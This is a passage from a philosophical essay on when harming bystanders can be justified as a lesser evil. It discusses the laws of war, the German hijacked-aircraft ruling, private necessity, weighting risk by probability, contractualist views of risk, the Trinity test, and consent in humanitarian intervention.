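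Article 57(3) has the weakness that Lazar finds in any test that applies only to equally effective options. Suppose bombing the bridge beside the flats would delay the column for two days instead of one. The advantages are probably no longer similar, so the rule does not apply. The Protocol still forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage, but a raid could pass that test even if the second day of delay were not worth the extra deaths. Another part of Article 57 reduces this problem by requiring all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics. A marginal comparison would address it directly by weighing the extra day of delay against the extra deaths.

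The Protocol's line between soldiers and civilians also differs from the moral line between liable people and bystanders. The Protocol permits attacks on a conscript resisting an invasion, who may have wronged nobody, but forbids attacks on a propagandist who campaigned for the invasion and may share responsibility for it.

A soldier who breaks these rules cannot plead that this saved lives. In *The Laws of War and the “Lesser Evil”*, Blum (2010) argues that the law therefore demands "an excessive sacrifice of lives" in many cases. Blum's three case studies are torture to prevent an imminent attack, the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and an Israeli practice in which soldiers used local residents to help arrest suspected militants in the West Bank. The army claimed that this practice reduced the danger to neighbours if an arrest turned violent.

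The usual reason for allowing no exceptions is that the rules already balance military needs against human suffering. Blum thinks this explains why an army may not break the rules to win more easily, but doesn't justify forbidding anyone to break them to reduce suffering. Blum also considers moral prohibitions, uncertainty, the slippery slope and the practical needs of courts and lawmakers, and concludes that none justifies excluding the defence altogether.

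Blum would keep the existing rules but add a "humanitarian necessity" justification. The defendant must have acted to minimise harm to people other than their own compatriots, and must reasonably have expected the act to achieve this directly. There must also have been no less harmful way to produce a similar humanitarian outcome. So a defender of the Hiroshima bombing could not count the lives of American soldiers who might have died invading Japan.

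The last condition resolves Ferzan's puzzle in favour of the least evil, but the word "similar" raises the same problem as Article 57(3). If an alternative would save 90 per cent as many people and harm only a tenth as many, a defendant could argue that its outcome was not similar. Blum accepts that the laws of war would collapse if a state could justify carpet-bombing a capital by claiming that this would end the war sooner. The proposed conditions would exclude many such claims, but courts would still have to judge wartime predictions that are very hard to check.

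### The hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt. After this incident and the attacks of September 11, the German parliament passed the Aviation Security Act. Section 14(3) allowed the defence minister to have an aircraft shot down if someone intended to use it to kill people and, as a necessity condition, if force was the only way to stop it. Six people who often travelled by air challenged the Act, and the Federal Constitutional Court declared section 14(3) void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006).

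The court's main objection was that the state would be treating innocent passengers and crew as mere objects by killing them as a means to save others. Philosophers would call these deaths a side effect, because shooting down the plane would work just as well if the passengers were not on board. The court therefore gave people whom the state would kill as a side effect the kind of protection that many philosophers reserve for people killed as a means. Rodin takes a similar view of side-effect killing.

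Supporters of the law argued that the passengers were doomed anyway. If only lost lifetime counts, shooting down the plane takes a few minutes of life from each passenger and may save thousands of people on the ground. The judges replied that the constitution protects every life equally, however little of it remains. They also doubted that a minister could know the passengers were doomed. A pilots' association had told them that interceptor crews can see very little of what happens on board, and that a hijacker's aims are usually a matter of speculation. The Frankfurt hijacker turned out to be a confused man acting alone, who landed after the authorities met his demands.

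The judges also dismissed the claim that people who board a plane consent to being shot down, calling it an "entirely preposterous fiction". They were equally firm that hostages do not become part of the hijackers' weapon. The state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but only by constitutional means, and it has a duty to protect the passengers too.

The court held that human dignity did not rule out shooting down a plane if everyone on board was an attacker. It reasoned that holding attackers responsible for their choices respects them as people, and that they can save themselves at any time by giving up the plan. This made the interference with their right to life less serious. The judges still asked whether shooting them down would be necessary and proportionate, much as one would under the weighting view. They placed the risk of a mistake on the people in control of the plane,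 who could show that they were harmless by turning away or landing. The provision was void even for such cases, but only because the federal parliament had no power to enact it.

The judgment is almost absolutist, but the judges left open whether citizens might have to give up their lives to stop an attack aimed at destroying the state itself. They also did not decide how a criminal court should treat someone who shot down a plane without legal authority.

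### What a moral argument can take from the law

American drafters would acquit the person who floods the farm, while German judges would not let parliament authorise shooting down the plane. The two positions are partly compatible, since a legislature may have good reasons not to authorise in advance an act that would be right in rare cases. But they differ too much for statutes to settle the moral threshold.

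Legislators also have aims besides getting morality right. *Private Self-Defence and Necessity in German Penal Law* (2014) treats a state's rules on self-defence and necessity as a sign of how liberal it is and how much solidarity it demands from its citizens. A country could therefore require more of bystanders because its politics are more communal. Ferzan argues that criminal law leaves out many of the distinctions philosophers draw because it relies on clear rules and on what a defender reasonably believed.

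The structure the codes share is better evidence than their thresholds. The German and American codes both require necessity whether the harm falls on an attacker or on someone else, and both add an explicit balancing test for harming someone else. This fits the view that harm to bystanders mainly needs more weight, not a different kind of necessity test. But lawyers borrow from each other, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each country had reached it independently.

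### Paying for justified harm

The Civil Code also treats the two boat owners differently after the storm. Section 904 entitles the neighbour to compensation, while the owner of the drifting boat normally gets nothing under section 228.

The best-known American case on the subject is *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). A steamship had finished unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a violent storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through, and the waves threw it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the crew had acted prudently. It still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had saved the ship by deliberately keeping it where it damaged the dock. If the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing. Two judges dissented,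 arguing that a dock owner who lets ships moor there accepts the risk of storms.

In *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, Bazargan (2016) uses this legal doctrine, known as private necessity, to argue that the conscientious driver can be liable. Some philosophers think it unfair to hold the driver liable when he has done everything he was morally required to do. Bazargan compares him with an injured walker who breaks into an empty cabin to find bandages and call for help. The walker also acts rightly but owes the cabin's owner for the window and the supplies, so acting permissibly does not always protect a person from liability.

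One could answer that owing money afterwards differs greatly from being liable to attack beforehand, since the cabin's owner may not use force to keep the walker out. Bazargan replies that the owner may not do so because the walker would die, whereas collecting the money later would kill no one. That reason doesn't apply to the driver, whose car will kill the pedestrian unless someone stops it.

Paying for a window is a much smaller burden than suffering a serious injury, so it is still unclear whether someone who acts rightly can be liable to such an injury. Bazargan holds that the driver is liable to some harm but not to death, and that killing him would have to be justified partly as the lesser evil.

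Private necessity covers people who save themselves or their own property. American courts have often denied compensation to owners whose houses officials destroyed to stop a fire from spreading through a city. Compensation may also be impossible because the victims are dead, as everyone would be after human extinction. But where the owner is alive and the city can afford to pay, the lack of a legal remedy is poor evidence that the owner is owed nothing. It would be odd if someone whose house was destroyed to save a city had a weaker moral claim to compensation than someone whose dock was damaged to save a ship.

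## When the harm is a risk and not a certainty

The engineer knows that diverting the trolley will kill the workman, whereas someone who drives a friend to the airport takes only a tiny risk of killing a pedestrian. It would be wrong to kill a pedestrian to save a friend a bus ride, but nearly everyone thinks driving the friend is permissible. A bystander's right must therefore give less protection against a small risk of death than against certain death.

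According to Stockholm University, Robert Nozick was the first to discuss risk in a theory of rights. If the right not to be put at risk of harm were as strong as the right not to be harmed, we would have a duty to avoid a very wide range of ordinary actions. The right against risk could instead weaken as the probability of harm falls, or disappear below some threshold probability.

### Multiplying by the probability

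Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives a simple rule for shrinking it. If an act that is certain to violate a right has a reason of weight W against it, an act with a probability p of violating that right has a reason of weight p × W against it. Adding this to the ratio from earlier sections, an act that might kill H bystanders passes if

G ≥ k × p × H,

where G is now the good that the act can be expected to achieve.

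Suppose k is 5 and the drive to the airport has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a pedestrian. The drive must then do at least as much good as saving five ten-millionths of a life. If the pedestrian would otherwise have lived another 40 years, that is about ten and a half minutes of life, and a lift to the airport may well be worth that much to the friend. The rule can therefore permit ordinary driving while counting a pedestrian's death five times over. If a slower route would halve the danger, the rule requires the driver to take it unless the delay would be worse for the friend than losing about five minutes of life.

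This calculation puts minutes of convenience and years of life on one scale. Some philosophers reject that, including the contractualists discussed below.

### Absolute prohibitions and the two skiers

Absolutists cannot use the rule. They hold that no amount of good outweighs the prohibition, which gives it infinite weight, and an infinite weight multiplied by a small probability is still infinite. Huemer considers three alternatives. Absolutists could forbid any act with the slightest chance of breaking the prohibition, but that would forbid nearly everything. They could apply the prohibition only when the agent is certain, but then it would almost never apply. Or they could set a probability cut-off, such as the 0.1 per cent that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses as an example. Any particular cut-off looks arbitrary, and Alexander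 made the same complaint about thresholds for lives saved.

Cut-offs have a worse problem, which Jackson and Smith (2006) illustrate with two skiers in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Each skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. The marksman believes that he ought to kill culpable attackers in defence of others but must never kill an innocent threat. He can't tell whether either skier knows about the avalanches.

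Suppose the cut-off is 10 per cent, and each skier independently has a 6 per cent chance of being innocent. The marksman may shoot either skier, considered alone. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or about 11.6 per cent, so apparently he may not shoot both. Judging each shot separately would allow him to shoot both, but if he could kill both with one bullet, the risk of that single shot would exceed the cut-off. It is hard to believe that he may kill them with two bullets but not with one.

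The probability rule avoids this result because both the expected harm and the expected good add up. Even if an innocent skier's death counts a hundred times as much as a life saved, shooting one skier has a weighted expected harm of 6 and saves ten people. Shooting both has a weighted expected harm of 12 and saves twenty, regardless of how many bullets are used.

An absolutist might accept that the first shot makes the second one wrong. Huemer replies with the example of criminal trials. Suppose there is an absolute prohibition on punishing innocent people, which applies when the risk of doing so exceeds a cut-off of 1 per cent, and courts convict only if the chance of innocence is no more than one in 100,000. After about 1,000 convictions at that standard, the chance that the courts have punished at least one innocent person passes 1 per cent, and after a million it is above 99.99 per cent.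 If the cut-off applies to the whole series, almost any large country would have to stop punishing criminals. If it applies to each juror's own record, someone who has already served on a jury may need stronger evidence to convict than a first-time juror does.

### A separate limit for each person

In *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008), Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply that the cut-off can work if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. We should then ask separately how likely the marksman is to wrong each skier. Neither faces more than a 6 per cent chance of being wronged, so he may shoot both, with one bullet or two. The courts may stay open too, since no defendant runs more than a tiny risk of undeserved punishment.

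The original problem can return when several acts endanger the same person. In Huemer's stronger objection, a soldier can end a just war in any of three ways, each of which will save many times more people than it kills. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building containing 500 people, with a 10 per cent chance that all of them are innocent; otherwise none are. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people.

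With a limit of 10 per cent per person, the soldier may not shoot the brother but may launch the missile, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10 per cent chance of dying. The expected number of innocent deaths is about 0.1 for shooting the brother, 50 for bombing the building and a million for the missile. Defenders of the individual limit could add a limit on the total, which would rule out the missile. But unless the total limit was very strict, the soldier would still have to bomb the building instead of shooting the brother.

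Absolutists can instead put a ceiling on the value of saving lives. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, saving any number of lives is never worth more than 100 units, while killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. Nobody may then knowingly kill an innocent person to save others, but an agent may run up to a 10 per cent risk of doing so if enough people are in danger. The drawback is that once the value of the lives saved is near the ceiling, saving a million more people adds almost nothing.

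### Whether taking a greater risk makes a killing worse

The probability rule uses p to discount a harm that may not happen. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) argues that the probability also affects how seriously the agent wrongs the victim if the harm does happen. In his example, Allie, a demolition worker, is about to blow up a building to clear a site. In one version, workers have checked the building and heard nothing, and Allie thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that someone is inside. In another, she hears a voice that might be a television, and thinks the chance is 80 per cent. In both versions, she goes ahead and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside through no fault of his own. Lazar thinks she wrongs him more gravely in the second version.

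Lazar's first reason is disrespect. If Allie goes ahead when the risk is 80 per cent, she shows that she values avoiding an innocent death at no more than 1.25 times the profit from the demolition. If she goes ahead at 1 per cent, she might value it at up to 100 times the profit. His second reason is security. People are secure only if their safety doesn't depend on luck, and someone willing to proceed at 80 per cent leaves far more to luck than someone who has shown only that she would proceed at 1 per cent.

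A critic could say that the greater risk makes Allie more blameworthy without making the killing any worse. Lazar replies that a killing can be worse even if the killer is no more to blame. If someone had secretly given Allie a drug that made her reckless, she would probably be blameless, but her act would show Bruce just as much disrespect. This example is not fully convincing, because an act that results from a drug may not express Allie's attitude to Bruce. The argument from security doesn't have this weakness.

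Lazar also applies the view to lesser-evil justifications, so a riskier killing needs more good to justify it. If killing either of two people would achieve the same good, and neither is in fact liable, the agent should kill the one who seemed more likely to be liable.

Lazar illustrates the effect with numbers. Intentionally killing an innocent person scores −100 if the agent was certain they were innocent and −50 if certain they were liable, with other cases in between. When there is an even chance that the target is innocent, killing them scores −75 if they are, so the expected score is half that, −37.5. The simple rule would give −50. An objective worth 40 units would justify the killing on Lazar's numbers but not on the simple rule.

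So an argument that risk makes killing worse can make some risky killings easier to justify. On the same scale, a 1 per cent chance that the target is innocent counts for only about half as much as under the simple rule. Both results depend on where the scale starts. If the least risky killing scored −100 and riskier ones scored worse, small risks would keep their usual weight and large ones would count for more. Lazar's argument supports scoring the two killings differently, but it does not establish which of these scales to use.

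Lazar judges the disrespect in a risky act by the probability of harm that the agent sincerely and sanely believes. If Allie hears a human cry in central London and sincerely takes it for a bushbaby, her act shows no more disrespect than her mistaken belief implies. That may be right about disrespect, but it would be a poor test of whether she may proceed, because careless people would face a lower standard simply for failing to notice the danger. Lazar's definition of necessity is a better test of that because it uses the judgment of a reasonable agent with the same evidence.

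### A billion separate risks and one shared risk

Suppose a factory's emissions give each of a billion people an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, and the actual number will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. Now suppose an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all of them. The expected number of deaths is again 1,000, but there is a 99.9999 per cent chance that nobody will die.

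The factory is a strong objection to the idea that protection disappears below some level of risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that several philosophers have dealt with risk by ignoring sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. If the factory's owner may ignore a one-in-a-million risk to each person, he may kill about 1,000 people for a trivial gain. We could avoid this by considering the chance that the factory kills anyone, which is practically 100 per cent. But the chance that the experiment kills anyone is one in a million, so the laboratory's owner could ignore it, although the expected loss is the same.

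Under the probability rule, both projects need the same amount of good to justify them. With k at 5, each must be expected to save at least 5,000 lives or do something equally valuable. This seems a reasonable starting point, but there are at least two reasons to be more demanding about the experiment.

If the experiment goes wrong, it destroys a whole population, along with its institutions and shared projects. Any loss beyond the billion individual deaths, including the loss of later generations, has to be added to H.

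An error in the estimate is also much harder to discover when the risk is shared. If the factory's true risk is one in a thousand, it would kill about a million people if it kept running, but someone would probably notice the excess deaths early enough to shut it down. The experiment would almost certainly end without incident even if its true risk were one in a thousand, and its supporters might take this as evidence that it was safe. People who impose a shared risk may not get a chance to correct their estimate, so they need better evidence for it before they start.

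Some would be less demanding about the experiment because it will probably harm no one. Expected-death calculations also raise doubts. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström thinks this number deserves very serious weight but is not decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Häggström's caution is reasonable, but it doesn't support treating the risk as zero.

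### Each person's prospects or the losses that result

Contractualists believe that an act is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. They compare people's complaints one at a time and do not add them together, so no number of headaches outweighs a death. Risk is a problem for them because they can judge complaints either *ex ante*, by each person's prospects beforehand, or *ex post*, by the losses people actually suffer.

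The main defence of the first approach is Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and Social Risk*. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's central example and criticises the view. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death |
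| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 children whose names are known die |

On the ex post approach, vaccine 2 is unacceptable because at least one child will almost certainly die, and that child's loss is worse than a paralysed leg. Frick asks us to consider one child, Ann. If full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, vaccine 1 gives her 8 and vaccine 2 gives her an expected 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, we can tell each of them that we did what was best for them on the evidence we had. We can't say this to the 1,000 named children under vaccine 3, so Frick prefers vaccine 1 to vaccine 3.

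The argument is persuasive, and the ex post approach has trouble justifying ordinary activities such as driving. In a large country, driving is certain to kill someone, and that person loses far more than any driver gains in convenience.

Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on ignorance. Suppose doctors have tested every child and found exactly 1,000 for whom vaccine 3 will fail, but a computer fault has destroyed the list of names. Each child's prospects are now the same as under vaccine 2, so Frick has to permit vaccine 3, even though the same 1,000 children will die as before. Frick accepts a similar result where finding the names would be very expensive, provided there are justifiable limits on what we should spend to find them.

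The result in another of Rüger's cases is harder to accept. A villain is holding 26 hostages in glass boxes and will kill them all unless you choose whom he shoots at. He can shoot at Zeta, who is behind thin glass and will die, or at the other 25, who will survive behind thicker glass but be disfigured, reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists of both kinds would save Zeta. But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is behind the thin glass. Letting him shoot at that box gives each hostage an expected well-being of about 9.62, compared with 9.52 for the alternative, so Frick's view now favours letting the unknown person die. It is hard to see why not knowing who that person is should make this acceptable.

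*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes to fix this problem by discounting complaints according to the objective risk, not what we happen to know. The children's genes have already determined whom vaccine 3 will fail, so losing the list would make no difference. Rüger doubts that such objective probabilities exist, and they would in any case be of limited help to someone who has to decide without knowing them. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under, which would also make it easier to explain what we owe victims afterwards. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that prospects alone cannot explain why the victims of a useful but risky practice should receive compensation.

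For harm to bystanders, neither approach can replace adding up the expected losses. The strongest individual complaint about a one-in-a-million risk is the same whether the risk falls on one person or a billion, but a lesser-evil justification depends on the total expected loss to everyone. Many bystanders also gain nothing from the risks they bear, unlike the children in Frick's example, who stand to gain from the vaccine.

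Lazar gives another reason not to rely only on individual prospects. Suppose Allie knows that one of ten people might be inside the building, and that each is equally likely to be the one. The chance that she will kill Bruce in particular falls from 80 per cent to 8, but she seems to wrong him just as much. Lazar hasn't reached a settled view, but the case suggests that spreading a danger over more people does not make it easier to justify.

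### The Trinity test

Before the Manhattan Project exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945, in a test called Trinity, some of its physicists wondered whether the explosion might set off a chain reaction that would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to Häggström, most of them thought it probably wouldn't, but three of them examined the question more closely because so much was at stake.

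Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy released by fusing nitrogen nuclei with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation. They found that the losses would always be greater, so the reaction should die out. They still ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. The report dates from 1946, a year after the test, but the physicists were presumably no more certain before it.

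The calculation did not produce a probability of disaster. If it was correct, the probability was practically zero, so the risk lay mostly in the possibility that it contained a mistake. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a serious mistake was one in 10,000, and that if there was one, the bomb had a one-in-100 chance of igniting the atmosphere. The overall risk would then have been one in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected number of deaths would have been about 2,300.

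Nearly all of those people were bystanders who knew nothing of the project, and many lived in countries that were not at war. People downwind in New Mexico also faced a much more likely danger from radioactive fallout, and the Army did not warn them.

To show that the test was necessary, a defender must compare it with waiting until the physicists had done more work, as well as making the more natural comparison between having the bomb and not having it. People were still dying in the war with Japan, which was a serious reason not to wait. The American government also wanted a result in time for the Potsdam conference, which opened the day after the test, but that is a much weaker reason for endangering everyone.

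Suppose a delay would have led to 10,000 deaths. With k at 5, and before counting anyone not yet born, the delay would have been worthwhile if it removed a risk of more than about one in 1.15 million. The project's leaders had no reason to make this comparison if they thought the physics was settled, but Häggström objects that they did not know it was settled.

On Lazar's account, if the building is empty and nobody could have been inside, Allie wrongs nobody by blowing it up, though she may be blameworthy for taking the chance. Scientists now know that the bomb tested in 1945 could not have ignited the atmosphere, so the people who authorised the test may likewise have wronged nobody by risking ignition. But this doesn't show that they were justified in going ahead.

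### Splitting a large risk into small acts

A large risk can look acceptable when it is divided among enough people. The factory's owner can truthfully tell each of a billion people that their chance of death is one in a million. Someone who considers only individual risk will miss the 1,000 expected deaths.

Dividing the risk over time has a similar effect. Häggström warns against approving each new AI model separately whenever its chance of causing human extinction is below some fixed level. If that level were 2 per cent and each release independently carried that risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. The total risk would be the same if several companies made these releases between them, although each could say it had taken only a few small risks.

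The probability rule does better than a cut-off, but it can still go wrong if people count the same benefit more than once. Suppose a company is building a water-treatment plant in 1,000 stages, and each stage has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a neighbour. The finished plant will save two lives, and an unfinished one will save nobody. With k at 5, the whole project has a weighted harm of 5 and a benefit of 2, so the company should not start. But a manager who weighs the harm from one stage against the benefit of the finished plant will compare 0.005 with 2 and approve the stage. Managers could approve all 1,000 stages this way, counting the same two lives each time.

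A manager at the first stage should therefore count the risks of every later stage that the benefit depends on. Once only 400 stages remain, however, finishing the plant has a weighted harm of 2, which its benefit just matches. The company may then be justified in finishing a project it should never have begun. As with the Engineer who tore up the safe track, the best verdict is probably that the company may go on but has already wronged the neighbours by putting them in this position.

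## When the people at risk also stand to benefit

The neighbours of the water-treatment plant face a risk of death for other people's benefit. In other cases, the act endangers the people it is meant to save. In 1999, NATO ran a bombing campaign to protect Albanian civilians in Kosovo. As Eggert (2018) recounts in *Harming the Beneficiaries of Humanitarian Intervention*, its pilots flew above the reach of Serbian anti-aircraft fire, which made their bombing less precise. NATO suffered no casualties, but the campaign killed an estimated 500 civilians.

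A beneficiary is someone put at risk by an act meant to protect them. Beneficiaries have done nothing to become liable, but they differ from bystanders because they are already in danger and stand to gain from the act.

### McMahan's argument

In both *Humanitarian Intervention, Consent, and Proportionality* (2009) and *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, McMahan argues that harming beneficiaries can be easier to justify than harming bystanders. Suppose a rescuer can save Victim from a murderer only by breaking either Victim's arm or a bystander's arm. Victim would be much better off with a broken arm than dead, so the rescue makes up for the injury, but a bystander would get nothing in return.

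McMahan extends this reasoning to war. Soldiers may sometimes fight in a way that is safer for themselves and riskier for civilians, provided the action reduces the danger those civilians already face by more than it adds. He concludes that NATO's forces were entitled to shift some of the risk of the Kosovo campaign onto the people they were protecting. He also thinks other considerations, such as soldiers' professional duty to take risks, may count against this.

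How much difference the benefit should make is unclear. Eggert imagines a rescuer who can save someone either by inflicting 10 units of harm on that person or by inflicting 1 unit on a bystander. As Eggert reads McMahan, the rescuer should inflict the 10 units on the person being saved. That is hard to believe, and the argument about the broken arm doesn't require it. If harm to a bystander counts five times as much as harm to a beneficiary, the weighted harm is 5 for the bystander and 10 for the beneficiary, so the rescuer should harm the bystander.

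### Eggert's objections

Gerhard Øverland, who holds a view like McMahan's, argues that civilians have good reason to accept some risk to be rid of a murderous government. Eggert replies that they have even better reason to prefer a rescue in which someone else bears the risk. A civilian who gains from high-altitude bombing would gain more if the pilots flew lower. Eggert's reply seems right. The fact that civilians are better off than if NATO had not intervened may show that the campaign was proportionate, but not that flying high was necessary.

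Eggert also argues that a benefit can't make up for a harm as serious as death. Suppose a murderer has pushed Victim off a cliff, and Victim is hanging from the edge. A rescuer can pull him up in a way that has a 50 per cent chance of dropping him, or in a way that has a 50 per cent chance of dislodging a rock that will kill a bystander below. Eggert thinks the fact that Victim stands to benefit doesn't settle who should bear the risk, and suggests that the rescuer could toss a coin.

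The coin toss is hard to defend. If the rescuer drops Victim, Victim is no worse off than if nobody had tried to help, whereas the rock would kill someone who had been in no danger. The second method raises Victim's chance of survival by 50 percentage points over the first, but it raises the bystander's chance of being killed by the same amount. It would be wrong to kill a bystander to save one person, and it is still wrong when both probabilities are halved.

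The objection is stronger when a rescue kills people who would otherwise have lived. Suppose a regime is going to kill 1,000 members of a group of 10,000, and nobody knows which ones. Bombing would reduce the regime's killings to 100 but would itself kill 200 members of the group. Each person's risk of death would fall from 10 per cent to 3 per cent. Yet about 180 of the 200 people killed by the bombs would have survived the regime, and the rescue does not compensate them for their deaths. McMahan points out that Albanian Kosovars benefited as a group. Eggert objects that killing some members of a group to save others is not like breaking one person's arm to save that person's life.

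McMahan's defenders can reply, as Frick does about vaccines, that each person's prospects beforehand are what matter. All 10,000 people have reason to want the bombing, since none of them knows whom it will kill. Eggert has two worries about this reply. It may show how to share a risk fairly within a group, but it doesn't explain why that group should bear the risk instead of the soldiers. Commanders also have to count the deaths they expect, even if they don't know who will die.

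Neither worry shows that the benefit is irrelevant. If the bombs were going to kill 200 bystanders across the border, a weight of five would make those deaths count as 1,000, and the bombing would be disproportionate to the 900 lives it saved. When the 200 come from the group under threat, there is a good case for counting each death as one, because the bombing improved each person's prospects. Their deaths still count, though. If flying lower would kill 50 civilians instead of 200, but also 20 pilots, then flying high kills 150 more civilians to save 20 pilots. To justify that, NATO would need some other argument, perhaps that its pilots have no duty to accept so much danger for strangers.

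Eggert's main objection is that these civilians benefit only because someone is threatening to violate their rights. They were entitled not to face the threat at all, so Eggert thinks escaping it can't reduce their protection against further harm that nothing could make up for. If Victim had tripped over the cliff edge, Eggert would let the rescuer choose the method that might drop him. It is strange that the bystander should be less safe because a murderer pushed Victim, since the bystander had no more to do with the push than with a stumble.

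The point is much more persuasive when the rescuer created the danger. An arsonist who breaks someone's arm while carrying them out of the fire can't claim that the rescue makes up for the injury, because the victim had a right that he not start the fire. In *Compensating Beneficiaries*, Eggert argues that working out what a victim is owed sometimes requires asking what people ought to have done rather than what would otherwise have happened.

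### Actual and hypothetical consent

An act can be good for someone who doesn't want it. Parry (2025), in *Intervention and Consent*, discusses several ways people's wishes could affect whether a rescue is justified. Actual consent can reduce the weight of a harm even if the person gains nothing. If a bystander willingly accepts the risk from a grenade that will save five hostages, that risk should count for less. But the consent must be valid, and people living under a dictatorship may have been misinformed or threatened.

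When people can't answer, a rescuer may have to rely on hypothetical consent, which is what they would say if they could. Doctors may normally give an unconscious patient a blood transfusion if there is no sign of a refusal. But if the patient has a tattoo refusing transfusions on religious grounds, that past decision seems to rule out a transfusion. Massimo Renzo argues that even without a tattoo, a doctor who knows the patient's convictions should follow them. Hypothetical consent therefore depends on a person's own values, and the prospect of a longer life is only evidence that they would agree to treatment.

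When a whole population is at risk and can't be reached, one could ask exiles or survivors of similar conflicts to speak for them. But exiles often have different political opinions from those who stayed, and they won't be exposed to the bombing. Parry suggests that explicit consent may be necessary when an intervention is risky and the abuses are less extreme, while the absence of widespread refusal may be enough in a desperate emergency.

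### Refusing to be rescued

Parry developed an account of refusal in an earlier article, *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* (2017). In one example, Victim is riding in a lift when Aggressor starts sawing through the cable. A passer-by could shoot Aggressor, but Victim is a committed pacifist and refuses to be defended. Many philosophers think the passer-by then must not shoot. Parry's explanation is that Aggressor's liability removes an objection to killing him but doesn't supply a reason to do it. On Parry's account, the main reason to kill Aggressor is that Victim would benefit, and Victim has the authority to stop others from using his own good to justify what they do.

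Lazar disagrees, arguing that Victim can't make his life less valuable by refusing help, so everyone still has a reason to save it. Parry answers that the same reasoning would allow a doctor to force a transfusion on a competent patient who had refused one.

The passer-by could also claim to be preventing an injustice, whatever Victim wants. Parry doubts that this is a strong enough reason to kill. Suppose someone can stop only one of two falling rocks. The wind dislodged the first, which will kill one person and break another's leg. A murderer pushed the second, which will kill one person. Parry thinks it is clearly better to stop the first, so preventing a murder can't be much more important than preventing an accidental death.

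Now suppose there are five people in the lift and four refuse. The passer-by may still shoot, because saving the fifth person is enough to justify killing Aggressor. But the refusals matter if the only available weapon is a grenade that will also kill a bystander. Saving five people might justify the bystander's death, but once four have refused, the passer-by can count only the fifth person's life, and killing a bystander to save one person is disproportionate.

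Parry's test is to ask whether the rescue would be justified if the people who refuse did not exist. If N people are in danger, R of them refuse, and the rescue would kill H bystanders, the condition is

N − R ≥ k × H.

### Whether this gives a minority a veto

If k is 5 and one bystander is at risk, a single refusal among the five people in the lift forbids the grenade. All five will then die, including the four who wanted to live. Critics say no one should have this control over whether other people are saved. McMahan and Frowe both think refusal makes no difference to a group's defence if even one member wants to be rescued. Bowen (2021), in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*, sides with Parry in rejecting the objection about control.

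Part of the answer is that a small minority has this power only when the numbers are close to the threshold. If 100 people were in the lift, 96 would have to refuse before the grenade became disproportionate.

Parry also considers whether the lone refuser, Rafi, has a duty to consent so that the others can be saved, just as he would have a duty to pull four people out of a shallow pond. Parry replies with a case in which a trolley is heading for four people. Diverting it would kill a bystander, and saving four is not quite enough to justify that. Barry, standing safely nearby, could step onto the track and raise the number in danger to five. Parry thinks Barry has no reason at all to do so, because the four people's claims have already been weighed against the bystander's right and found insufficient. Using them again as a reason to tip the balance would count them twice. This argument also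 gives Parry an answer to Alexander's example of dragging an extra person into danger.

The comparison isn't perfect, because Barry would have to create a new danger before there was a fifth life to save, while Rafi is already in danger and his consent would save his own life along with the other four. But without Rafi, the other four have no right to the bystander's death. If he had taken the stairs, they could not have complained if the passer-by refused to throw the grenade. So it is reasonable to let Rafi decide whether his life may be used to justify killing someone, even though the result is terrible for the others.

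### A surgeon's choice

Suppose a disease has a 40 per cent chance of killing a patient, and a surgeon could perform any of three operations.

| | No operation | Operation A | Operation B | Operation C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the operation kills the patient | 0% | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Chance that the disease kills the patient | 40% | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Total chance of death | 40% | 15% | 19% | 9% |

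Operation A reduces the patient's danger from the disease by 35 percentage points and carries a 10 per cent risk. If the patient agrees, the surgeon can count that risk as 10 points, which makes the operation easily proportionate. The risk needs no extra weight because the weight protects people from being sacrificed for others, and here the person at risk is also the one who benefits. If the risk fell on a bystander, a weight of five would raise it to 50 points, and the operation would be disproportionate.

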